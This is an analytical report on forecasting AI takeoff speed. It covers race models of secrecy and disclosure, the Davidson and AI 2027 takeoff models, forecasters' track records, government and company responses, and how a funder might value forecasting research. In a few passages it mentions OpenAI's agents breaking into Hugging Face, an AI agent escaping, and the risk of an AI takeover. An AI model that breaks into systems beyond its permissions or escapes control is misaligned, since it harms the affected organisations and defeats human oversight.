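The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If state 1's score is 0.5 higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is 62% when *m* is 1 and 95% when *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the chance that the state with the higher score wins approaches 100%, as in the earlier model.

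Luck can reverse the earlier result. Publishing capabilities lets states that are far apart compete less, but it makes closely matched states cut safety to get ahead. The second effect can outweigh the first when a small lead is decisive. If luck matters more, closely matched states gain little by cutting safety, so public information is safer than private information. In one example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, which is safer changes when *m* is about 6.

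The paper's historical cases illustrate how information about a rival can calm a race or speed it up. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly, but by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had only four. Accurate information might have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed a close rival, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. These cases are illustrations chosen to fit the model, and the Cold War gave both countries many other reasons to compete.

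A state that learns it is far behind may not become more careful if it is hostile enough to its rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the same model, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. A laboratory game can't show how a government would behave, but the result is a reason to doubt that telling a rival it is losing will make it more careful.

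A forecast of takeoff speed could affect a race even if it contains no information about who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues think states probably consider a race more decisive when they expect rapid progress. If so, a forecast of fast takeoff could lead rivals to cut safety by convincing them that even a small lead will settle the race. Their model does not test this effect directly because it varies what states know about capabilities.

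### When rivals can watch and respond

Transparency looks better if rivals can change course during the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and both companies risk losing all future profits whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of that research. Each company may agree to advance only as fast as safety research if it expects that breaking the agreement would make the other start racing immediately.

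Secrecy weakens that threat. Suppose safety advances at 40% of the companies' top speed and a company can hide its progress for six months. If it races in secret while its rival goes only as fast as safety advances, it gains a lead of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 months of top-speed development before the rival can respond.

The greater the danger, the more secrecy an agreement can withstand. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year of top-speed development raises a company's profits at a rate of 50% and lowers its rival's at 30%, and that both discount future profits at 25% a year. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that no agreement to keep pace can last if getting ahead of safety carries an annual disaster rate below 12%. At 13%, an agreement can last if companies can hide their progress for no more than about four months. At 20%, it can last even if they can hide their progress for almost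 three years.

Credible evidence of danger and faster disclosure of progress can therefore each make restraint possible. Neither guarantees it, because racing remains an equilibrium at all of these disaster rates. If each company expects the other to race, both may race even when they would be better off keeping pace.

Fudenberg and Koh favour disclosure because the companies in their model can respond to what they learn. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses only once, so it can't later punish a rival or make a deal. So before disclosing who is ahead, people should check whether the companies could respond by slowing down together. If they could only rush to finish, disclosure is more dangerous.

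### Publishing, sharing privately or withholding

Forecasters can weigh the benefits of publishing a forecast against the racing it might encourage. In the treaty example, each percentage point added to the probability of fast takeoff lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.4 points. Suppose publishing a forecast helps governments prepare, which raises the chance of a good outcome by 3 points, but also raises the probability of fast takeoff by 5 points, which lowers that chance by 2. The net gain is 1 point. If sharing the forecast only with regulators and evaluators adds 2 points to the chance of a good outcome and raises the probability of fast takeoff by just 1 point, the net gain is 1.6 points, so private sharing is better. Publication does more harm than good if it raises the probability of fast takeoff by more than 7.5 points.

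Forecasters should usually publish forecasts of what policies would do if adopted, because many governments can use them and they don't help any company much in a race. The case for publishing evidence of danger is also strong, since companies are more likely to restrain themselves if they believe a disaster would ruin them too.

Sharing information about who is ahead needs more care. An evaluator with access to every leading company could give all of them the same information at the same time, which would make secret racing harder. Giving it to only one government or company might help that side race. It may be safer to say nothing when enmity is high, a small lead is decisive and the rivals have no way to agree on limits. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust harder to build, and the missile race shows that rivals may make alarming guesses when they lack information.

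The best details to withhold from the public are technical ones that would help others automate research. Regulators and independent evaluators should still see them, because otherwise nobody outside a company can check its conclusions. Forecasters can publish the overall estimate and its uncertainty without the details, as METR did after Anthropic removed evidence from its report, but readers then have to trust the evaluator. A forecaster who expects the details to leak should judge sharing them privately as if it were publishing them.

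Companies may be tempted to call a result dangerous when it is merely embarrassing. To prevent this, a funder can decide before the research starts who will receive the results, and have someone with no stake in the company judge any request to withhold them.

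## How accurate takeoff forecasts have been and who has acted on them

The invented foundation could put a value on a forecast because it knew how often the forecaster was right in each kind of takeoff. Nobody knows this about real forecasters, because there has been no takeoff to test them against. People can still check how the best-known models reach their answers, how well the modellers have predicted ordinary AI progress, and whether anyone has changed a decision because of a forecast.

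### What goes into the models

Davidson's 2023 model starts with his guess of how much computing power it would take to train AGI using 2020 algorithms, with a median of 10³⁶ operations. He also guessed that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks. The model simulates growth in spending on chips and research, with AI doing more of the research as it improves, and estimates when AI could automate 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks.

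Davidson used the model to form his own probabilities, which assume that AGI arrives by 2100. He gave a 10% chance that going from 20% to 100% would take less than three months, 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten. He warned that these figures were not robust. They depend heavily on the computing power needed for AGI, which nobody can measure until someone builds it. If his median estimate had been 10³¹ operations, he would have raised the chance of a takeoff in under a year from 25% to 40%.

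*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), published with *AI 2027*, starts at a much later stage of AI development. It assumes that in March 2027 a company has a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding for AI research as well as the best human coder, but 30 times faster and in many copies. It then estimates how long reaching superintelligence would take if the computing power for training stayed fixed. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how long people would need without AI's help and how many times faster AI would make the research.

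| Milestone | Median date | 80% interval | Speed of software research compared with people alone | Time people alone would need for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | | 5 times | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 250 times | 95 years |
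| Superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | 2,000 times | |

In the second step, for example, people alone would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. At 25 times the human pace, the step would take nine months, and at 250 times, less than a month. Because the pace rises during the step, it takes a little under four months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast for the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year, which falls between a fast takeoff and a slow one. The median alone leaves out most of the forecast, because the 80% interval runs from three months to more than 70 years. They thus give at least a 10% chance that superintelligence would not arrive this century without more computing power for training.

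Even this interval leaves out some uncertainty, because the simulation treats the research speeds in the table as known, although they are guesses. The simulation also leaves out growth in computing power, which would probably bring the later dates forward.

### Disputes about the inputs

The 25-fold speed for a superhuman AI researcher came from three methods. The first multiplied the speedups from each way such an AI could help and gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was too high. They trusted 25 partly because the other two methods, both based on surveys, gave 26 and 24.

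That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both survey methods include the same 2.5-fold increase for making every researcher as good as the best one. This figure is a judgement based on asking eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An error in it would affect both results equally.

Small changes to other guesses also matter. The 19 years in the table is based on the assumption that people would take five years to get from an automated average researcher at the company to a superhuman one. If that took ten years instead, the 19 years would become 60, and with the same research speeds the step would last about eleven months instead of nearly four.

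The modellers disagree about *r*, the return to research in the software feedback loop. Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions imply that *r* is about 4. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by 2025. He mainly measured how much less computing power new algorithms need to match old models. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses new abilities that the old algorithms could hardly reach. Their analogy is that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess program. The analogy is a good reason to think Davidson's method misses something, but it can't be used to work out how much to add to his estimate.

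Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued that *r* is probably near or below 1 after allowing for the data and computing power that experiments need. On their view, a software explosion would stop before making AI ten times more efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that experiments limit progress but think *r* will stay well above 1.

Another objection is that the slowest task limits the whole process. If gathering data from people takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could choose better experiments, so each advance would need fewer of them. This answers the objection in principle, but their largest speedups require AI to choose experiments far better than any person can, and they have no data on abilities beyond the human range.

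Some critics think the framework determines the answer before anyone enters a number, so testing whether a software explosion is possible would be more useful than refining the inputs. The modellers reply that many of their simulations contain no such explosion and that sceptics can enter their own estimates. Both points are true, but someone who rejects the chain of milestones cannot express that view by changing the estimates.

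In December 2025, the modellers added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuition because there isn't enough evidence to do otherwise. It can still be useful, since people without a model also rely on intuition and show less of their reasoning. Other teams could at least check the calculations, but Sarma and colleagues say that nobody outside has systematically tried to reproduce the influential models, look for coding errors or try different assumptions, as researchers would in climate science.

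### How well forecasters predicted the run-up

*AI 2027* also made checkable predictions about 2025 and 2026. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted. That figure depends on how the scores are combined. Averaging by category gives roughly 58–66%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, partly because seven of them were about computing power.

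Some predictions were too high and others too low. In the scenario, AI would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing either 4% faster than predicted or 34% slower. The slower result came from a comparison with a graph that the group had originally published with an error.

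The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that matters most for takeoff. The blog Second Thoughts highlighted that score and objected that the overall 65% relied on measures remote from what AI can do in the real world. One of the graders replied that the 17% mostly reflected a changed view of how much AI had been helping at the start. The AI Futures Project says it made its original estimate before METR's trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. It thinks AI's help did grow during 2025, but only to about the level it had originally estimated for early that year.

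By August 2026, the group put the pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's, with 75% as a typical figure. This is not clear evidence that progress had sped up, because the group had removed some old predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Some of the scenario's newer political predictions did badly. For example, China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a single national effort.

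The scenario was faster than most of its authors expected, so a slower pace does not show that the group was overconfident. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The group's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland himself expected one around 2030 because he allowed for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He now thinks his own date looks better.

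Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on his 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it broadly right about the following four years, while admitting that it misdated American chip controls and predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came. This is an impressive record for something written before ChatGPT. But the praise comes from Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*, and people noticed his predictions because they had turned out well, while nobody knows how many similar posts from 2021 went wrong.

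Other forecasters have also been too optimistic on some measures and too cautious on others. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, participants expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual top score was 81%. AI companies' revenue, however, was about twice the forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that overestimating benchmark scores probably shouldn't change the views of forecasters as a whole by much. People can agree about scores and still disagree about AGI, because some think the tests are a poor measure of real work.

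A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the opposite mistake. He had expected that, when results are cheap and easy to check, AI could handle programming tasks about four times as long as those it can handle on METR's tests. His *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the difference is about twentyfold.

Experts who expect slower progress have been revising their forecasts upward. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. The institute also concluded in 2026, based on recent benchmark results, that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Those experts could still be right about takeoff, because AI could score well on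 benchmarks long before it transforms the economy.

### Forecasts that keep moving

The *AI 2027* group has changed its dates considerably. Its December 2025 model put fully automated coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026). On 10 November 2026, soon after METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project said in the title of an update that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all".

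The August update shows why the dates can move so easily. One of its methods extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI now makes coding twice as fast, that the amount by which this multiplier exceeds 1 doubles every five months, and that coding will be fully automated when the multiplier reaches 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If the multiplier were only 1.04 today, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give 2030.

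Kokotajlo became more confident because extrapolations from coding speed, revenue and the length of coding tasks all gave him similar dates. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the group admits that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Agreement among three forecasters who had worked independently would be stronger evidence.

Sarma and colleagues consider it healthy for forecasters to change their minds when the evidence changes, but this is awkward for anyone who has acted on the earlier forecasts. Someone who founded a five-year training programme in January 2026 because automated coding seemed five years away would have had reason to regret it by November.

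### Little evidence about takeoff itself

Almost all of this record is about AI progress before takeoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives fast takeoff a 30% probability and slow takeoff 70%. They think progress at about 75% of *AI 2027*'s pace was 40% likely if a fast takeoff is coming and 50% likely if a slow one is. Learning that this was the actual pace should lower their probability of fast takeoff only to 26%. The grading would matter more if fast and slow takeoff implied very different progress in 2025, but they mostly imply similar progress.

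In February 2026, the AI Futures Project calculated that at 65% of the original pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The calculation assumes that a scenario that was too fast before takeoff is too fast by a similar factor during it. That might be wrong, because progress could be slow at first and then accelerate sharply once AI can do the remaining research tasks. At the time, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the length of takeoff was about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

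METR's study of Anthropic comes closest to a direct test. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and METR's central estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was also 1.9. The match is partly luck, because METR's estimate was very uncertain and compared recent progress with earlier progress, while the scenario compared research with and without AI. The takeoff forecast also depends on later speed-ups of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 times, which nobody has observed.

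The modellers have already changed their takeoff estimates before any takeoff has happened. In August they added to their model the time it takes to train a new AI system after researchers find a better algorithm, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely. The model still leaves out AI that speeds up the design and production of chips, and including it would make the slowest takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, adjusts for such gaps by hand. He caps many of the simulated takeoffs at ten, five or two years, and makes a quarter of them last at least six months to allow for delays that nobody has thought of. These choices directly affect how likely fast and slow takeoffs seem, and there is no data yet to check them against.

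*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three major predictions from Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* as on track and one, that openly released models would fade, as clearly wrong. It lists two more as open and two as too early to grade. The essay's prediction of an intelligence explosion has not yet been tested.

Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. A takeover that soon would come before the four-year doubling of the world economy that Christiano's definition of slow takeoff requires. Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely. He says people should have changed their minds months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI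 were already saying about their work. He wants plans that would work whether or not superintelligence comes in 2027.

### Who has acted on takeoff forecasts

US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, citing The Guardian, says he appeared to refer to it in an interview about the AI race with China. The Antena 3 article also quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the scenario a work of fiction.

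None of these accounts connects the scenario to a government decision. Around the same time, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported signs that politicians were starting to take AGI seriously. An official who expected a takeoff in 2027 could have supported the ban to help America win the race or opposed it to keep some safeguards in place, so the fact that Vance read the scenario doesn't show what he concluded from it.

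A takeoff forecast more clearly shaped *AI 2040: Plan A*, the same group's July 2026 proposal. The group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, mainly because it expects a fast, dangerous takeoff. It proposes to do this by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. But the forecasters wrote this plan themselves, so it doesn't show that forecasts persuade anyone else.

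Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had more power to act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others. Amodei also wrote that AI self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

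The essay came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it is hard to separate the incident's effect from that of Amodei's expectations. The incident alone would be a good reason to improve security, but slowing the entire industry makes more sense if AI is also about to improve faster than people can secure it. Amodei seems to have relied mostly on what he could see inside companies rather than on a published model of takeoff.

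People responded differently to similar evidence. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would match his commitment to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk also supported Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump rejected guardrails on AI, saying that the only guardrail it needed was a strong, smart president. Outside evaluators can tell people how fast a company is moving, but the promise to admit them does not oblige the company to slow down.

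The GovAI paper of September 2026 is a clearer case of takeoff expectations leading to a demand. Its authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, want governments to take a larger role before a possible intelligence explosion. Their argument is based on how the feedback loop might work and on recent measurements of how much research AI does, so it doesn't depend on any AI agent having escaped. Pachocki and Clark can see evidence that outsiders can't, which makes their concern more informative, though their companies have an interest in how governments regulate AI.

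Congress has so far responded to these warnings with more meetings than laws. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reported plans for Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra to brief senators for an hour on 16 September. Two weeks later, the AI Futures Project testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. But a critic quoted in Common Dreams pointed out that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings planned for the next four months and was prioritizing a bill about college sports.

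METR's report may have had more influence than any of the models. It led the AI Futures Project to shorten its timelines and preceded Christiano's call for a pause. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that by late November OpenAI had published figures on how quickly its models were getting better at predicting text, and had asked other companies to do the same so that people could use the figures to help set the pace of AI development. Measurements of current progress seem to persuade people who had discounted forecasts of it.

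### Why officials make little use of forecasts

Sarma and colleagues give several reasons besides the shortage of conditional forecasts. One is that no forecaster can show a track record. They cite a study of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. No evidence shows whether AI researchers, who know the technology, or superforecasters, who know how to forecast, deserve more weight on AGI.

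Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In large surveys of AI researchers, describing the same level of AI differently can shift the median forecast date by ten to fifteen years. An official may reasonably wonder how much a forecast reflects the design of the questionnaire.

Officials who believe the same forecast can still disagree about what to do, because they have different goals, budgets and attitudes to risk. Forecasts also rarely reach the people who write plans unless someone senior insists on it. Sarma and colleagues doubt that departments will combine forecasting and planning without direction from senior leaders.

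One proposal is for governments to treat AI takeoff as defence planners treat a war over Taiwan. Planners ask whether a war is plausible, how serious it would be and whether anyone is ready, and they prepare without waiting to agree on its probability. This approach would let officials prepare for a fast takeoff without trusting any particular date. But they still need rough probabilities to decide how much of a limited budget to divert from preparing for other plausible disasters.

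A vivid scenario is easier for politicians to use than a probability distribution, which may be why Vance read *AI 2027*. But as Lifland acknowledges, each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. If 2027 passes quietly, a politician who remembers that year but not the interval stretching past 2100 may dismiss the forecasters entirely.

Officials may also count the same opinion several times, because forecasters and staff at AI companies often know one another, read the same reports and respond to the same incentives, so they can all make the same mistakes. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to fund forecasters who are independent of AI companies, and to bring in economists, historians of technology and others who might question the existing group's shared assumptions.

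## Choosing which takeoff research to fund

Funders of takeoff research could choose from the hundreds of AI questions on forecasting websites, but people may enjoy forecasting things that would be of little use to a foundation or a government. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts which topics in AI forecasting deserved research, and the experts ranked how to make forecasts guide action among the highest priorities.

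### Finding informative questions

One way to find better questions is to ask people what would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI will cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people surviving) by 2100. Each person named earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the outcome.

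Eight superforecasters filtered the questions by spending about a minute on each, then spent longer on a small selection. The team compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular ones from the websites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

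The most informative question scored 6.34% of the theoretical maximum. It was about whether AI will kill more than a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it and the world will then fail to reduce the risk of similar disasters. The highest-scoring popular question, about whether OpenAI will say it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. The Manifold question with the most traders, about AI movies, scored 0.00%.

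To calculate these scores, let *U* be extinction and *C* the event in the question. The distance between a new probability *p* and an old probability *q* is:

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* × log₂(*p* / *q*) + (1 − *p*) × log₂[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)]

The expected change in belief is the average distance over the two possible answers:

P(*C*) × D(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*))

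Dividing this by the person's initial uncertainty about *U*, measured in bits, gives the percentage of the maximum. A question that fully resolved *U* would score 100%. These are the same bits that measured the value of a tip to Kelly's gambler. The 80% accurate takeoff forecast, which provided 0.18 of a possible 0.72 bits, would score 25%.

One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance. This person saw a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections or other parts of ordinary life. If that happened, they would raise the risk of extinction to 10%. For the average to stay at 0.1%, the risk must fall to 0.05% if it doesn't happen. The expected change is then:

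0.005 × 0.529 + 0.995 × 0.00022 = 0.0029 bits

The initial uncertainty was only 0.0114 bits, so the question scored 25% for this person. Its average score was 3.55%, but would have been about 0.5% without this answer. A single strong opinion is also why the question about a million deaths ranks first.

The scores are a poor guide to which question is best. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, so the starting point was unstable. Many people also found conditional forecasts hard, and at first gave answers that contradicted each other. The comparison also favours the interview questions, because the questions on the websites were not chosen to be about extinction.

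The experts, who put the risk at 17% on average, rated some questions very differently from the superforecasters. The experts' most informative question, whether the world will still lack an aligned AGI in 2070, scored 14.7% with them but only 0.37% with the superforecasters. The experts' questions for 2050–2070 averaged 5.9% and those for 2030 only 0.63%, so most of the evidence that would change their minds will come too late for anyone preparing for a takeoff in the next few years.

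Even so, the method seems worth copying in a cheaper form. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shortening the interviews, collecting one or two questions from each person, and using language models to help.

### From changed beliefs to changed actions

McCaslin and colleagues' "value of information" measures how much an answer would change beliefs about extinction, not how much it would change what anyone does. It is also of little use for judging what a question would teach us about takeoff speed. The question closest to takeoff, about AI doing executives' jobs or research becoming more productive than it was in 1930, scored only 0.26% with the superforecasters. They might learn a lot about takeoff from the answer and still barely change their estimates of extinction risk.

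A funder can work out what such forecasts are worth to a decision by using the earlier formula for the value of a forecast, with the scenario that matters in place of extinction.

Suppose an emergency programme costs $10 million and does $40 million worth of good if takeoff is fast, but none otherwise. It is worth funding only if the probability of fast takeoff is above 25%. A funder who puts that probability at 20% can pay to answer one of two questions.

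| Question | Possible results for the probability of fast takeoff | Score | Value for this decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will chip supply keep growing? | 80% chance of rising to 24%, 20% chance of falling to 4% | 5.2% | $0 |
| Can AI run research projects alone? | 50% chance of rising to 28%, 50% chance of falling to 12% | 4.1% | $600,000 |

The chip question has the higher score, but neither answer to it would make the programme worth funding. Answering the research question has a 50% chance of raising the probability to 28%, in which case the programme would do $11.2 million worth of good for $10 million. That is a net gain of $1.2 million half the time, or $600,000 on average.

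The order reverses for a funder who can divide a budget between fast and slow takeoff, with the logarithmic returns used earlier. For this funder, the chip question is worth 2.6% of the budget and the research question 2.0%, because the funder can respond to any change in the probability. Researchers who want to rank questions should therefore first find out what kind of decision the answers are for.

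### A disagreement about effects

The 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute addresses takeoff more directly. The experts and superforecasters surveyed nearly agreed on the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress once they assumed that AI could outperform people on month-long research projects.

Superforecasters and experts disagreed much more about what acceleration would do to the world. The survey covered four extreme outcomes, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every outcome, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

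The two groups raised their estimates by similar factors, but they started so far apart that the same proportional increase could lead to different decisions. If acceleration tripled both estimates, the superforecasters' would rise from 0.5% to 1.5% and the experts' from 18% to 54%. A government that would take emergency measures at 30% would then act only if it believed the experts. Another study of whether AI research will accelerate could not settle which group is right.

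Part of the dispute may be about words. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided. Wording the question more clearly could remove that difference cheaply. The superforecasters also expected technical and physical barriers, and human intervention, to limit the effects. Engineers could study some of those barriers now, for example by estimating how quickly robots could build power stations.

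METR recommends investigating the experts' disagreement before running a larger survey. That seems right, since the pilot's experts did not represent the field and adding participants might only measure the same confusion more precisely. Sarma and colleagues want research to show whether experts disagree about facts, models or values, a useful distinction because more data can settle a dispute about facts but not one about values.

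### Inputs that could change a decision

Takeoff models have many uncertain inputs, and some are more worth researching than others. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, both start with the computing power needed to train AGI.

Nobody can measure that input yet, so funding is better spent on estimating *r*, the return to software research. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, the threshold above which progress accelerates on its own.

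Suppose the funder of the emergency programme thinks *r* is equally likely to be above or below 1, and would give fast takeoff a 35% probability if it is above and 5% if it is below. These average to the original 20%. Learning whether *r* is above 1 would be worth $2 million, which is half of (0.35 × $40 million − $10 million). If the funder already knew that *r* was above 1, learning whether it was 2 or 4 would be worth nothing for this decision, unless one of those values lowered the probability of fast takeoff below 25%.

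Another good target is how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back automated researchers. A simple model is:

research output = labour^*a* × computing power^(1 − *a*)

A hundred times as much labour with the same computing power makes research ten times as fast if *a* is 0.5, but only 1.6 times as fast if *a* is 0.1. At the lower value, governments could slow a takeoff by limiting chips, and they would probably see one coming, because companies would have to build data centres first. If *a* is high, limits on new chips would do much less to slow an explosion driven by software.

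Companies could estimate *a* by giving similar research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing the results. CSET finds that outsiders depend on patchy information that companies choose to release, and that existing evidence, including benchmark scores, is not good enough to forecast the automation of AI research. Recent transparency laws do not focus on this problem. A grant that gets researchers access to company records may therefore be more useful than one for another model built on the same guesses.

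### Pricing one project

The 80% accurate forecast was worth 12% of a foundation's budget when the foundation could divide its money between preparing for fast and slow takeoff. For a foundation with $100 million, that is $12 million. Funding research to produce the forecast is worth less than that, because the researchers may fail or finish too late, and the foundation may ignore the result or learn the same thing from somebody else.

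Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project has a 20% chance of producing such a forecast. If it does, there is a 70% chance that the forecast comes in time. If it comes in time, there is a 30% chance that the foundation acts on it, and then a 50% chance that the foundation would not have learnt the same thing anyway. The project is worth:

$12 million × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = $252,000

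The foundation should pay at most about $250,000 for a project that might produce a $12 million benefit. The table changes one factor at a time. In its first row, the lower and higher values are for forecasts that are 60% and 90% accurate.

| Factor | Starting value | Lower value | Project is worth | Higher value | Project is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the forecast, as a share of the budget | 12% | 1.3% | $27,000 | 22% | $462,000 |
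| Chance of producing it | 20% | 5% | $63,000 | 50% | $630,000 |
| Chance that it comes in time | 70% | 20% | $72,000 | 95% | $342,000 |
| Chance that the foundation acts on it | 30% | 5% | $42,000 | 80% | $672,000 |
| Chance that the foundation would not have learnt it anyway | 50% | 10% | $50,000 | 90% | $454,000 |

The project is worth $7.5 million if every factor takes its higher value and $65 if every factor takes its lower one. The factors are unlikely to all be at their best or worst at once, but a funder who has only a vague idea of each one has almost no idea what the project is worth.

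Improving one factor can also make another worse. If the researchers took an extra year, they might raise the chance of producing the forecast from 20% to 30% but halve the chance that it comes in time. This would reduce the project's value to $189,000, so the extra year wouldn't be worth taking even if it were free.

The calculation assumes that a failed project does no harm. But researchers might produce a worthless forecast that the foundation believes is 80% accurate. Suppose it predicts fast takeoff as often as a forecast with that accuracy would, but at random. A foundation that followed it would do only as much good with $100 million as it could have done with $87 million and no forecast. If there is a 10% chance of such a forecast, and the chances that it comes in time and that the foundation acts on it are the same as before, the expected loss is about $270,000, slightly more than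 the whole value of the project. Part of any research budget should therefore go to checking the forecasters' methods and past results.

### Other ways to spend the money

The 12% measures how much of the foundation's ordinary spending the forecast can replace, so a dollar of direct safety work is worth one dollar. If the project costs $200,000, it is worth $1.26 per dollar spent, slightly better than direct work. If its chance of producing the forecast is 15% instead of 20%, it is worth $0.95 per dollar, and the foundation should fund direct work instead.

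The foundation could also pay someone to help its staff use the forecast, for example by writing plans for each possible result. If this cost $100,000 and doubled the chance of action to 60%, it would add $252,000 to the project's value.

The foundation could instead pay for monitoring, which means regularly measuring how fast AI is progressing. Measuring current progress is easier than predicting takeoff, and people seem more willing to act on measurements, but the results may come too late. The next table is based on an assumed 60% chance that monitoring produces equally useful information, a 40% chance that it does so in time, a 50% chance that it leads to action and a 40% chance that the foundation learns something it would not have learnt anyway.

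| Use of the money | Cost | Expected value | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct safety work | $200,000 | $200,000 | $1.00 |
| Takeoff forecast | $200,000 | $252,000 | $1.26 |
| Monitoring | $400,000 | $576,000 | $1.44 |
| Takeoff forecast with help to use it | $300,000 | $504,000 | $1.68 |

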